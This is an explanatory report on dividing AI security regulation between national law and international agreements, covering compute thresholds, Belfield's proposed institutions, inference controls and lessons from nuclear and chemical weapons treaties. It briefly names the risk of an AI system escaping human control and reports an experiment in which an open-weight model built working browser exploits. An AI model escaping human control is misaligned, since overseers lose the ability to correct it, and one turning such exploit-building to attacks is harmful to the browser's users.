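# Combining national AI regulation with international cooperation on AI security

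## What AI security means and why national rules alone leave gaps

AI security is protection against serious harm from AI through misuse, theft of models, cyberattack or loss of human control. Governments pursue it through domestic law, which can require a company to test a model or keep it off the market, and through commitments to one another. Inspectors, courts and fines enforce domestic law, but only inside one country. International commitments cover many countries but usually have no inspectors or courts of their own. Much of the difficulty of regulating advanced AI comes from fitting the two together. Governments are new to this, and held their first global summit on AI safety in 2023.

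AI policy covers much more than security, including privacy, discrimination by automated systems, copyright and jobs. A bank whose software unfairly rejects loan applicants may do grave harm, but mostly to people in the country where it lends, and that country's courts have jurisdiction over the bank. Governments also have good reasons to differ on such matters. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) note in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that the EU has cared more than the United States about privacy rights, and they think national policy should continue to reflect such differences. They see far more common ground on threats to public safety. It is therefore practical to handle AI security separately, because states need each other more on security and are more likely to agree about it. The two areas overlap, since an attack that exposes hospital records is also a privacy breach.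 Many writers use "AI safety" for roughly the same field as AI security.

### Models, weights and compute

Most proposals for AI security rules concern frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Trager and colleagues add that the model's capabilities must be sufficient to pose risks to public safety. A model can stop meeting the first criterion while still meeting the second, because it leaves the frontier as soon as better models appear but remains as useful to an attacker as before.

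Developers train an AI model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Weights are a digital file, so a thief can copy them exactly and carry them off on an ordinary storage device. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access through an interface it controls, while the developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download them.

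The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, describes the benefits and drawbacks of releasing a model's weights openly. Users can run the model privately, adapt it and do safety research that needs the weights. But the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban abusers or withdraw the model, and users can remove its safeguards.

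Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Because developers can estimate it before training starts, lawmakers can use it to set a compute threshold, above which legal duties apply. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A threshold fixed in law will therefore cover more models every year unless someone revises it.

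International agreements on AI can be binding treaties or voluntary declarations. A treaty creates legal obligations for the states that ratify it, while a declaration records what governments intend and can be ignored without breaking the law. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU agreed at the 2023 summit, is voluntary. The Council of Europe has produced a treaty on AI, but it deals mainly with human rights. *International Governance*, a textbook chapter from the French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), places the summit at the agenda-setting stage, with binding agreements still to be written and carried out.

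### Three limits of national law

A regulator's power to enter offices, demand documents and impose fines generally ends at the border. No country has a monopoly on AI development, as CeSIA points out, so no matter how strict American law became, developers elsewhere could still build and release systems banned in the United States.

This limit is weaker for a country with a large market. A company that sells worldwide may find it cheaper to build one product to EU standards than to maintain two versions, and other governments may copy the EU's text into their own law. Scholars call both routes the "Brussels effect". Governments can also use export controls, which are national rules requiring permission to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. But market access only influences people who want to sell in that market, so it gives the EU no leverage over a criminal group running downloaded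 weights on its own machines.

Harm from AI crosses borders easily. Fraudsters can aim AI-written phishing messages at any country, and someone could release an AI-designed pathogen far from where it was designed. In autumn 2026, researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users. The model used the fixes to find the flaws and built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*. Firefox has over 200 million users. Real attackers would face obstacles that this controlled experiment left out. Still, an American regulator had no say over whether Z.ai published the weights, and once it had, no regulator anywhere could recall the copies.

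Strict rules may also move activity abroad. A developer can shift a project to a country with looser rules, or stay and lose ground to a competitor there. Trager and colleagues warn of a "race to the bottom" in which states weaken regulation to give their own firms an advantage. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes signs of this in the United States and China. Lobbyists in Washington argued that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China, and senior legislators from both parties then opposed prominent safety proposals. The Chinese government also backed away from stricter proposals, amid discussion that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security".

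These episodes are decent evidence that fear of falling behind weakens rules, but much poorer evidence that companies actually leave, which firms have an interest in exaggerating. Competition can also push toward stricter rules, since firms that already face them at home may lobby for the same rules abroad so that their competitors carry the same costs. Trager and colleagues mention the belief that this helped persuade American industry to support the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

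### The matching limit of international agreements

A treaty places obligations on states. To turn these into duties for people and companies, a state normally has to pass a national law, known as implementing legislation. Someone, usually a national authority, then has to check that companies comply. A national authority is the domestic body that carries out a treaty and reports to the international organisation.

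Even ambitious proposals keep this arrangement. Trager and colleagues propose a new International AI Organization that would judge whether each country's system of regulation meets shared standards. Domestic regulators would still apply the standards and deal with the firms, and enforcement would rely on each participating state's own laws. They favor this approach because states that host frontier developers worry that foreign inspectors could carry secrets home, and because a domestic regulator can respond quickly to a violation. The drawback is that a country without a competent regulator adds little by joining. Its government may sign in good faith but have no staff who know how to test a model.

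### How quickly capability spreads

This matters more because dangerous capabilities don't stay for years with a few companies in one or two countries. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took the best open-weight models on December 3, 2026 and counted the days since a publicly available closed model had first matched each one's score on a common index. The lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* uses a different index and lists a similar average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The gap in general ability is therefore short, but these figures don't show it steadily closing. Raschka adds that the true lag may be longer, because companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

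The gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models is more relevant to AI security than the gap in general ability. AISI tested open-weight models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated networks, including a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best of them, GLM-5.2, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. In AISI's tests of models from January to September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. In a comparison summarised by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry at Epoch AI estimated that the later GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind, though some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

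Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes very little comfort from a lag of that size. He reads a June 2026 warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) as an acceptance that nobody can now confine strong offensive capability to benign users. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Both assessments can be right, because when the frontier moves fast, a model can be only a few months behind and still much weaker. AISI treats the lag as preparation time for defenders, which seems the most useful view. A national rule that keeps some hacking capability behind a company's interface delays its spread by perhaps half a year, unless the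 countries where open-weight developers work adopt something similar.

The cost of AI is falling as well. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that it fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. *The Price of Progress* (2025), co-written by Neil Thompson of MIT, gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year. Even at the fivefold rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $40 in two years. Roodman and Bye concede that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to the cost of real work. Criminals also have many costs besides computing.

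These are prices for running models. The cost of training a new frontier model is rising 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Few companies can afford to build at the frontier, so a handful of governments could in principle supervise all of them, while the number of people who can afford to use last year's capability grows very quickly. Rules are therefore easiest to apply before or during training, and only the few states that host the developers can do that.

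### Why two countries may both decline to act

In an invented example of the incentives, two countries each decide whether to require safeguards of their AI developers. A country that adopts safeguards loses 4 units by doing so. Each country without safeguards adds 0.3 expected disasters, and each country loses 10 units per disaster, wherever it began.

If neither country acts, there are 0.6 expected disasters and each country loses 6. If both act, there are none and each loses only the 4 it spent. If just one acts, the other still adds 0.3 expected disasters, so each country loses 3 from disasters. The country that acted also spent 4, so it loses 7 in total.

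| | B adopts safeguards | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A adopts safeguards** | A loses 4, B loses 4 | A loses 7, B loses 3 |
| **A does not** | A loses 3, B loses 7 | A loses 6, B loses 6 |

Suppose countries A and B are each deciding whether to adopt safeguards. If B adopts them, A loses 4 units by doing the same and 3 by declining. If B declines, A loses 7 by acting alone and 6 by declining. Either way, A loses 1 unit less by declining. B's position is identical, so both decline and each loses 6. This happens even though both countries are acting sensibly and care about preventing disaster, because A's safeguards prevent 6 units of harm but half of that benefit goes to B, while A alone bears the 4-unit burden of adopting them.

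An agreement that both countries keep reduces each country's loss from 6 units to 4. Each would still be tempted to cheat, because secretly dropping its safeguards would cut its own loss by 1 unit while raising its partner's by 3. Any penalty above 1 unit would remove the temptation if cheating were always detected, but the penalty would have to exceed 4 units if cheating were detected only one time in four. Repetition also discourages cheating, because if the partner responded by permanently abandoning its own safeguards, the cheating country would gain 1 unit this year but lose 2 every year after.

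The example uses 0.3 as both governments' estimate of the risk, but in practice their estimates may differ. If everything else stays fixed, a country whose estimate is above 0.4 gains by adopting safeguards alone and needs no treaty. A country whose estimate is below 0.2 expects to lose more under even a perfectly kept agreement than with no rules. At 0.1, for example, a government expects to lose 4 under the agreement and 2 without it, and it will refuse however well the diplomats draft the text. Arguments about the evidence of risk can therefore matter as much as arguments about terms.

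The countries in the example are also equal, unlike real ones. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Suppose that the larger country adds 0.35 expected disasters and the smaller adds 0.05. Each country loses 4 units whether neither adopts safeguards or both do, so a treaty requiring both to adopt them gains them nothing. The better deal is for the larger country alone to adopt safeguards and for the smaller to compensate it with between 0.5 and 3.5 units. Most states are closer to the smaller country's position, since they bear the risk but have little restraint of their own to offer in exchange.

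Finally, the example assumes that the two countries' risks add together. Baker and colleagues point out that for some dangers one-sided compliance may do little to reduce the risk, because a single insecure system could be enough to arm terrorists or escape human control. Suppose one country without safeguards produces the full 0.6 expected disasters by itself. A country that adopts safeguards alone then has a loss of 10, which is worse than before. But if its partner has safeguards, it loses 4 by keeping its own and 6 by dropping them, so it no longer gains by cheating. Each government would keep the agreement if it were confident that the other was keeping it, so the main difficulty becomes giving both governments that confidence.

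## Deciding which rules belong at national and which at international level

A rule on AI security involves writing a standard, making companies follow it, and checking the result. These tasks can be done at different levels. For instance, a group of countries could agree on how to test a model for hacking ability, while each government tests the models built on its own territory. It is therefore better to choose the level for each task separately than to classify "testing" as a whole as national or international.

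National rules are the sensible default because international coordination has drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists lost sovereignty, less room to experiment with different rules, and slow negotiations among them. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) identifies four reasons why states may accept these drawbacks: harm crosses borders, firms move to escape strict rules, some governments lack the capacity to regulate, and incompatible standards hinder trade and safety. These reasons show when cooperation would be useful, but its success depends on who has authority over whom, and on what governments can verify and safely share with each other.

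### A procedure in five questions

1. **Where does the harm fall?** If it falls mostly inside the country making the rule, that country can keep the whole measure and the procedure ends here. Dennis and colleagues accordingly find weaker benefits from internationalising rules on data privacy and bias. If much of the harm falls abroad, some part of the measure probably belongs in an agreement.
2. **Who has legal power over the actor?** Enforcement goes to that government, since a regulator has limited reach abroad, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes. If only a few states hold the power, they can start without waiting for everyone else. If a state has the power but no competent staff, its partners will have to lend it some.
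3. **Can outsiders check compliance?** If they can, a binding commitment makes sense. If they can't, a government should treat its partner's promise as a statement of intent and be slow to give up anything important in return.
4. **Must countries use the same rule?** Sometimes they need an identical number. More often a shared minimum is enough, or test results that another country can interpret.
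5. **Can governments share the information safely?** A report explaining how a model helped design a pathogen is dangerous in itself. In such cases governments can exchange conclusions, or keep the details within a small group.

The reasons for setting a rule nationally or internationally will often conflict. A stolen model can be used to hurt people anywhere, which favours international action on security, but a description of how a company guards its weights would help thieves steal them. It usually helps to split the tasks. Governments can agree on how strong the protection must be without sharing the details of how it works.

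### Belfield's four institutions

Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a full division of labour between national and international regulation in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Two of his four proposed institutions are based on the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the title refers to. He assumes that the most capable AI models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power, so governments can concentrate on the five to ten largest companies. He concedes that the case for his plan would be much weaker if that stopped being true.

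Domestic regulation comes first. It would apply to training runs above a compute threshold, which was typically 10²⁶ operations when he wrote, and would tighten in four phases:

- Companies notify the government before a large training run. Later they submit a risk assessment, and eventually they may need approval to begin.
- Companies tell the government how they protect model weights, and these protections gradually become binding standards.
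- Owners of large data centres report how customers use their chips, and later admit auditors, so that nobody can train a frontier model in secret.
- Companies share their safety tests. Independent bodies such as AI institutes then run their own, and regulators may end up deciding whether a company can release a model.

A company that refused to take part could lose permission to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips.

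An International AI Agency would then harmonise the domestic systems by writing common standards and monitoring compliance. It would also promote research and wider access to the benefits of AI. The organisation that Trager and colleagues propose would certify a country's whole system of regulation, while Belfield's agency would monitor companies and data centres and might inspect them itself. Belfield regards this as a difference of degree. The agency would grow out of existing cooperation, as AI institutes test the same generation of models, compare methods and turn the best methods into standards that governments endorse at summits. Monitoring would begin with easy checks, such as whether a company has published the safety policy it promised, and trial inspections of data centres would come last.

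The Secure Chips Agreement would help enforce the agency's standards. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of state-of-the-art AI chips to any country not found compliant with those standards. Stockpiling would not help such a country for long, because chips become outdated within a few years. Belfield also proposes introducing this agreement in phases. Exporters would first give each chip an identity and record its transfers in a register, which could start with reports from just six companies. They would then add random audits and build security features into the chips. They would withhold chips from countries outside the agency only in the last phase.

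The fourth institution is a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading companies to build the largest computing clusters and train frontier models on them. It would start with a pilot and grow if that went well. Later it could absorb private and national projects by getting first claim on new chips, and it might eventually negotiate monitoring arrangements with adversaries. The clusters would probably be in the United States, and the US government would make the main decisions. Belfield compares the partnership with a purely private and a purely national project on seven criteria. He ranks it best on five, including safety and legitimacy, and worst on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgement, and he doesn't claim they are conclusive.

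Access to chips connects all four parts. The agency can't harmonise domestic systems that don't exist, and exporters can't tell which countries should qualify for chips until the agency has standards and findings. But the agency will struggle to attract reluctant members until membership gives them access to chips. Belfield resolves this circular dependency by ordering the steps. Governments first build domestic rules and test models together because both are useful anyway, and exporters track chips because they already want to stop smuggling. Governments can decide later whether to make access to chips depend on compliance. The partnership is the easiest part to drop, since the other three could work without it.

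Belfield's plan built on a US executive order that required companies to report large training runs, but the government has since revoked it. On September 29, 2026, AI executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, objects that the companies' boards would handle the audits and that no government body would receive reports or punish violations. Belfield could treat the first phase of domestic regulation as nearly done, but part of it now has to be redone in the United States, the country that matters most to his plan.

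China is a deeper problem because the export controls in force when Belfield wrote already cut it off from advanced chips, so a threat to withhold them adds little pressure. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies that excludes China is the likelier outcome. Yet a Chinese company makes the strongest open-weight model, about three months behind the best closed ones. Belfield replies that his agreement would at least let China regain access to chips by accepting verified safeguards. That offer is worth something, but China would then depend on a supply that its rivals could cut off again.

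### Controls on running models

Much of Belfield's plan depends on training compute, but developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it reason for longer or connecting it to tools. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) classifies the controls available during inference, when a trained model is run, and judges which suit a domestic regulator and which suit an international agreement.

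Ansari started with 27 candidate controls, kept those with support in both the academic literature and commercial providers' documentation, and merged near-duplicates, which left 20. Fifteen of these already have a commercial basis, often because providers need them for billing or preventing abuse. Ansari then rated each control as a main lever, a support, irrelevant or structurally blocked in each of four settings, including domestic regulation and multilateral agreement.

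| Setting | Controls graded as main levers |
|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Metering use; identifying customers; licensing deployments; filtering outputs; limiting the rate of requests; switching a model off; restricting where a model runs |
| International agreement | Monitoring inference across data centres in different countries; proof from secure hardware of which model is running; cryptographic signatures on AI agents' use of tools; reports of capability tests; restricting where a model runs |

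Only the restriction on where a model runs appears in both rows. A treaty can cut off a customer only through a national regulator, which can order a company on its territory to do so. Certificates are better suited to the international level, because they are of little use abroad unless foreign governments trust whoever verifies them, and several countries together can set up a certifying body that none of them could make credible alone. Cloud platforms had ten main levers, more than any government, because they handle every request that passes through their systems. A domestic regulator will often have to work through them.

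Ansari's split between domestic and international roles is a useful way to organise the problem, but the evidence behind it is thin. A second rater, an engineer from outside the field, regraded the technical readiness of seven controls and agreed with Ansari on five. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 when large disagreements counted for more than small ones, and 0.53 when all counted equally. Nobody regraded the split itself, which follows partly from Ansari's definitions. The domestic setting is defined as one where a regulator has direct legal power, and the multilateral setting as one where states can build shared certifying bodies, so it is unsurprising that enforcement came out as domestic and verification as international.

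Ansari found none of the twenty controls adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and those that depend on a cloud platform don't work when someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine.

### Five measures

Applying the five questions to some common proposals gives this division:

| Measure | National tasks | International tasks | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release testing | Demand access to the model, test it, decide on release | Agree on methods and accept one another's results | People everywhere bear the risk, but the developer's home government is best placed to demand access. Results must be comparable, though the laws behind them can differ. Dangerous details stay restricted. |
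| Security of weights | Inspect companies and punish failures | Agree on a minimum level of protection | A thief can use a copy anywhere. Any country can safely exceed the minimum. Outsiders should see an audit result and not the defences. |
| Incident reports | Collect reports and investigate | Agree on definitions and pass on warnings | One fault can appear in many countries at once. Reports are hard to combine if each country counts different events. Unfixed flaws need careful handling. |
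| Chip exports | License sales and prosecute smugglers | Producing states agree on who may buy | A few governments control the supply. A buyer whom one turns away will try another, so their rules must match. Shipments leave records that partners can audit. |
| Cap on training | Stop companies that exceed the cap | Set one ceiling and verify it | One country above the ceiling may defeat the purpose. Secret cheating can pay, so every party needs strong evidence about the others. |

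Testing and incident reports are the easiest to assign to a level, and Dennis and colleagues find strong benefits from international work on both. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also all want outside scrutiny of frontier models before release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, announced a legislative proposal on testing in a 2026 essay. But all three executives want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. Other governments may be reluctant to accept US terms, because the body would mostly be testing US companies.

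Competition is the main reason to want a shared minimum standard for securing model weights. The research organisation RAND defines five security levels, and when Belfield wrote, no company had reached the third, which should stop criminal syndicates. The highest levels can mean intrusive vetting of staff, windowless rooms and a ban on personal devices. A company that adopted these measures alone would lose recruits to its rivals and move more slowly than they do, so Belfield doubts that any company will adopt them until governments require the same of its competitors. A domestic law removes this disadvantage between American companies, but removing it between American and foreign companies takes an international agreement.

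Experts disagree about chip exports: Dennis and colleagues find the benefits of internationalising chip distribution lower or mixed, while Belfield builds his whole plan around it. Much of this disagreement disappears once we consider who has legal power over the supply chain. According to the notes to a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines this requires. A worldwide treaty would add little to the control that a few governments already have. But none of those governments controls the whole chain, so they need an agreement among themselves.

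A cap on training sets a limit that no developer may exceed, so it goes much further than an ordinary compute threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty with a threshold above which developers face audits of their models, security and governance. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous advances in capability until development can continue safely. A country can introduce audits on its own at moderate cost. If it halts development alone, it falls behind other countries and most of the danger remains.

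A cap on training compute can work only if compliance can be checked. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, maintain that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that auditors can verify. Even with perfect verification, though, developers could reach some of the restricted capabilities while staying under the cap. Ansari suggests that a capability which takes 10²⁶ training operations in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another that uses more computation at inference. This hundredfold difference is more an illustration than a measurement, but it means the parties would need a quick way to change the cap.

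### Domestic rules first or a treaty first

Many governments would prefer to finish their own rules before negotiating. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the best case for this. It sees no current path to a strong international arrangement and expects any openings for cooperation to be narrow. It argues that the United States is most likely to seize one if it already has working rules that other countries can copy. Chatham House (2026) offers some historical support. The Chernobyl disaster led to international nuclear safety norms, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 led to new banking rules. Chatham House concludes from these and other cases that governance after a crisis works best when institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist. By that standard, the White House pledge is poor preparation because it creates no public body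 whose work another country could recognise.

If countries wait to negotiate, their national systems grow apart in the meantime. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that almost all of the twenty address the same four functions in similar terms, but with different legal forms, scope and force. South Korea has one broad statute, the United Kingdom and Australia spread their rules over many lesser instruments, and Chile and Nigeria have proposals that are not yet in force. Companies may also leave before negotiations start. Lancieri's *AI regulation* describes a simple model in which a government regulates, companies comply or try to escape, and the government then either tolerates some evasion or extends its rules across borders. Some rules will never pass at home first because a country would be worse off acting alone, as in the earlier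 two-country example, where doing so raised a country's loss from 6 units to 7.

People who want a treaty first argue that if competition stops each country from acting alone, waiting for domestic laws means letting development continue without restraint. Koh and Walton call for urgent international legal efforts in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026). Martin and Kelly argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (2026) that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China.

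They may well be right that both countries would be better off. But as in the earlier example, a deal that is good for both sides can still fail if either can cheat undetected. Each government needs evidence that the other is complying, and much of that evidence has to come from regulators who know which companies are training what. A government that signs before it has such a regulator can neither deliver what it promised nor prove its compliance. The treaty's own institutions also take time to develop. Belfield notes that the nuclear agency got its model agreement on inspections only thirteen years after its founding.

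Whether national law or international agreement should come first depends on the measure. Testing, securing model weights and incident reporting protect a country's own people and cost comparatively little, so a government can introduce them without waiting for others, provided it adopts definitions already used elsewhere. Chip-producing states have to negotiate with one another while they build their chip registers. For a cap on training, international negotiation has to come first. A legislature could still pass the cap in advance, to take effect only once named countries had adopted the same ceiling and inspectors had confirmed it. The country would then avoid the disadvantage of acting alone, and its negotiators could show the other side a law ready to take effect.

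## How nuclear and chemical treaties work through national authorities

Treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons already divide the work between national governments and international inspectors. Governments agree on a rule, pass laws that bind their own companies, and appoint a national authority to collect the companies' reports. International inspectors then check those reports. The treaty on biological weapons also requires national measures but has no inspectors. A 2004 UN Security Council resolution requires even states that never joined a treaty to pass such laws. Belfield's proposal for an AI agency and many similar proposals borrow from the nuclear system, whose record is more mixed than its popularity as a model suggests.

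### The nuclear bargain

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose text the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes, dates from 1968. It divides its members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, namely the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. Three articles contain most of the bargain:

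- **Article III** obliges the members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, the measures by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. It also forbids every member to export nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards will cover the material.
- **Article IV** protects the right of all members to peaceful nuclear energy, and commits them to help one another with equipment, materials and knowledge.
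- **Article VI** commits all members to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and disarming. It sets no deadline.

Many states think the nuclear powers have neglected Article VI. The members review the treaty every five years, and the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records the third failure in a row to agree on a final document. A dispute over Iran blocked the last attempt at consensus. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, warned the nuclear powers against assuming that other states will keep their commitments if disarmament stalls. The treaty still binds its 191 parties, and inspections don't depend on the conference.

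### From the treaty to a fuel plant

Under Article III, inspectors have no right of entry until a state concludes a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. For members without nuclear weapons, the agreement covers all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. The nuclear powers instead make voluntary offers, listing facilities from which the agency may choose. According to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), 191 states had some kind of safeguards agreement in June 2025, including a few outside the NPT. Three members that were required to have a comprehensive agreement still had none in force, although the treaty allows only 18 months from the start of negotiations.

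The agreement also obliges the state to run a national system of accounting for and control of nuclear material. The drafters of the standard agreement in 1970 wanted a national organisation to lay the foundations for international safeguards as far as possible, as the IAEA explains. At a plant that makes reactor fuel, the chain runs roughly like this:

1. The government sends the agency the plant's design, which the agency uses to decide where to measure material and install equipment.
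2. The operator weighs and records the uranium that enters and leaves, and takes stock at regular intervals.
3. The national authority collects these records and reports the totals to the agency.
4. Inspectors compare the reports with the plant's own books, measure samples, and check the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits.
5. If the state can't explain a serious discrepancy, the agency's board, on which 35 governments sit, can find it in breach and refer it to the Security Council.

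In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities. The quality of a country's national system is one of six factors the IAEA considers when it plans its work there. A government can use one office for several treaties. Australia's Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO), for example, handles the country's duties under the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the nuclear test-ban treaty.

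### Significant quantities and deadlines

Inspectors can't investigate every missing gram of nuclear material, so they need to know how much matters and how quickly they must notice a loss. For the amount, the IAEA uses the "significant quantity", which is approximately how much material someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive with, allowing for losses in manufacturing. It is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium below 20%.

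The IAEA's deadlines for detecting diverted nuclear material depend on how long a well-prepared state would need to turn the material into metal weapon components. This takes one to three weeks for compounds of highly enriched uranium and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. In a 2001 glossary, the IAEA therefore set a goal of detecting a sudden diversion within one month for unirradiated material that can be used directly in weapons, three months for irradiated material of that kind, and one year for material that needs further enrichment or irradiation.

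Iran's stockpile shows how this works. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates what Iran held on June 13, 2025, and the two largest items of concern convert as follows:

| Stock of uranium | Uranium-235, at most | One significant quantity | Significant quantities, at most | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 440.9 kg enriched up to 60% | 264.5 kg | 25 kg | 10.6 | One month |
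| 6,024.4 kg enriched up to 5% | 301.2 kg | 75 kg | 4.0 | One year |

The low-enriched stock weighs almost 14 times as much as the other, but it counts for less than half as many significant quantities, and inspectors can check it much less often. Measuring stocks this way lets the limited number of inspectors focus on the smaller one, which could be made into a weapon sooner.

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, a day after the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The United States joined the attacks, and the inspectors withdrew. Almost a year later, the agency had regained access only to the Bushehr power plant and could not give the size or location of the enriched stock. By November 2026, a one-month goal had gone unmet for 17 months. Inspectors had still not returned to any of the bombed facilities, and the agency did not know the exact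 location of one enrichment plant that Iran had declared, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports Iran's position that it can't discuss monitoring while it faces military threats. The agency replies that a state can't suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. The accounting had worked well, since inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg before the attacks. Other governments therefore knew fairly precisely what to worry about, but the accounting gave the agency no way to regain access.

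Even with full access, inspectors can't be certain of detecting a diversion. The 2001 glossary gives two standard probabilities that accounting checks would detect one, 90% and 20%. By the reasoning in the earlier two-country example, a 20% chance of detection means the penalty would have to be more than five times the gain from cheating to deter it.

### What Iraq and North Korea exposed

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that it had also been running a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings on a site they already knew. The inspectors had mostly been checking whether declared material was where Iraq said it was. As the IAEA later acknowledged, events in Iraq and then North Korea showed that inspectors must also look for material and activities that a state has not declared.

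The agency could do some of this under existing agreements, for instance by taking environmental samples at places inspectors already visited. The rest needed new legal authority, so in May 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol. Under it, a state reports on much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and inspectors can visit a wider range of places, usually with 24 hours' notice. Once a state has both its existing agreement and the protocol in force, the agency can try to reach a "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It can then inspect some facilities less often, which gives governments a reason to be more open.

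The conclusion is hard to obtain. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) counts 75 states that have it and 63 that have both agreements but are still under evaluation. The protocol is also voluntary, and in June 2025 it was in force in 144 states but not in 47 others with safeguards agreements. Iran stopped applying its protocol in 2021, and the agency says it can't give credible assurance about undeclared activities there until Iran resumes.

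North Korea exposed a weakness in Article X, the NPT's exit clause. It joined the treaty in 1985 but accepted comprehensive safeguards only in 1992, and inspectors soon found that their measurements did not match its account of its plutonium. It announced its withdrawal in 1993, suspended it a day before it would have taken effect, and announced it again in January 2003. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Article X allows any member to leave if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, provided it gives the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and its reasons. But the IAEA estimates that turning irradiated fuel into weapon components takes one to three months, so a state that prepares while it is a member could have enough metal for a bomb at about the time its notice expires. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* lists staying ready to return to North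 Korea "if and when requested" as one of the agency's goals.

### Chemical weapons and the duty to legislate

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, applies the same ban to every member. States that owned chemical weapons had to declare them and destroy them under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the 72,304 tonnes that eight states had declared. The convention then had 193 members. Israel had signed but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan had not signed it.

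Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the clearest model of a duty to pass implementing legislation. Each member must make it a crime for anyone on its territory to do what the convention forbids states to do, and must extend those penalties to its own citizens abroad. It must also help other members with legal cases, designate a national authority to deal with the OPCW, and report the measures it has taken.

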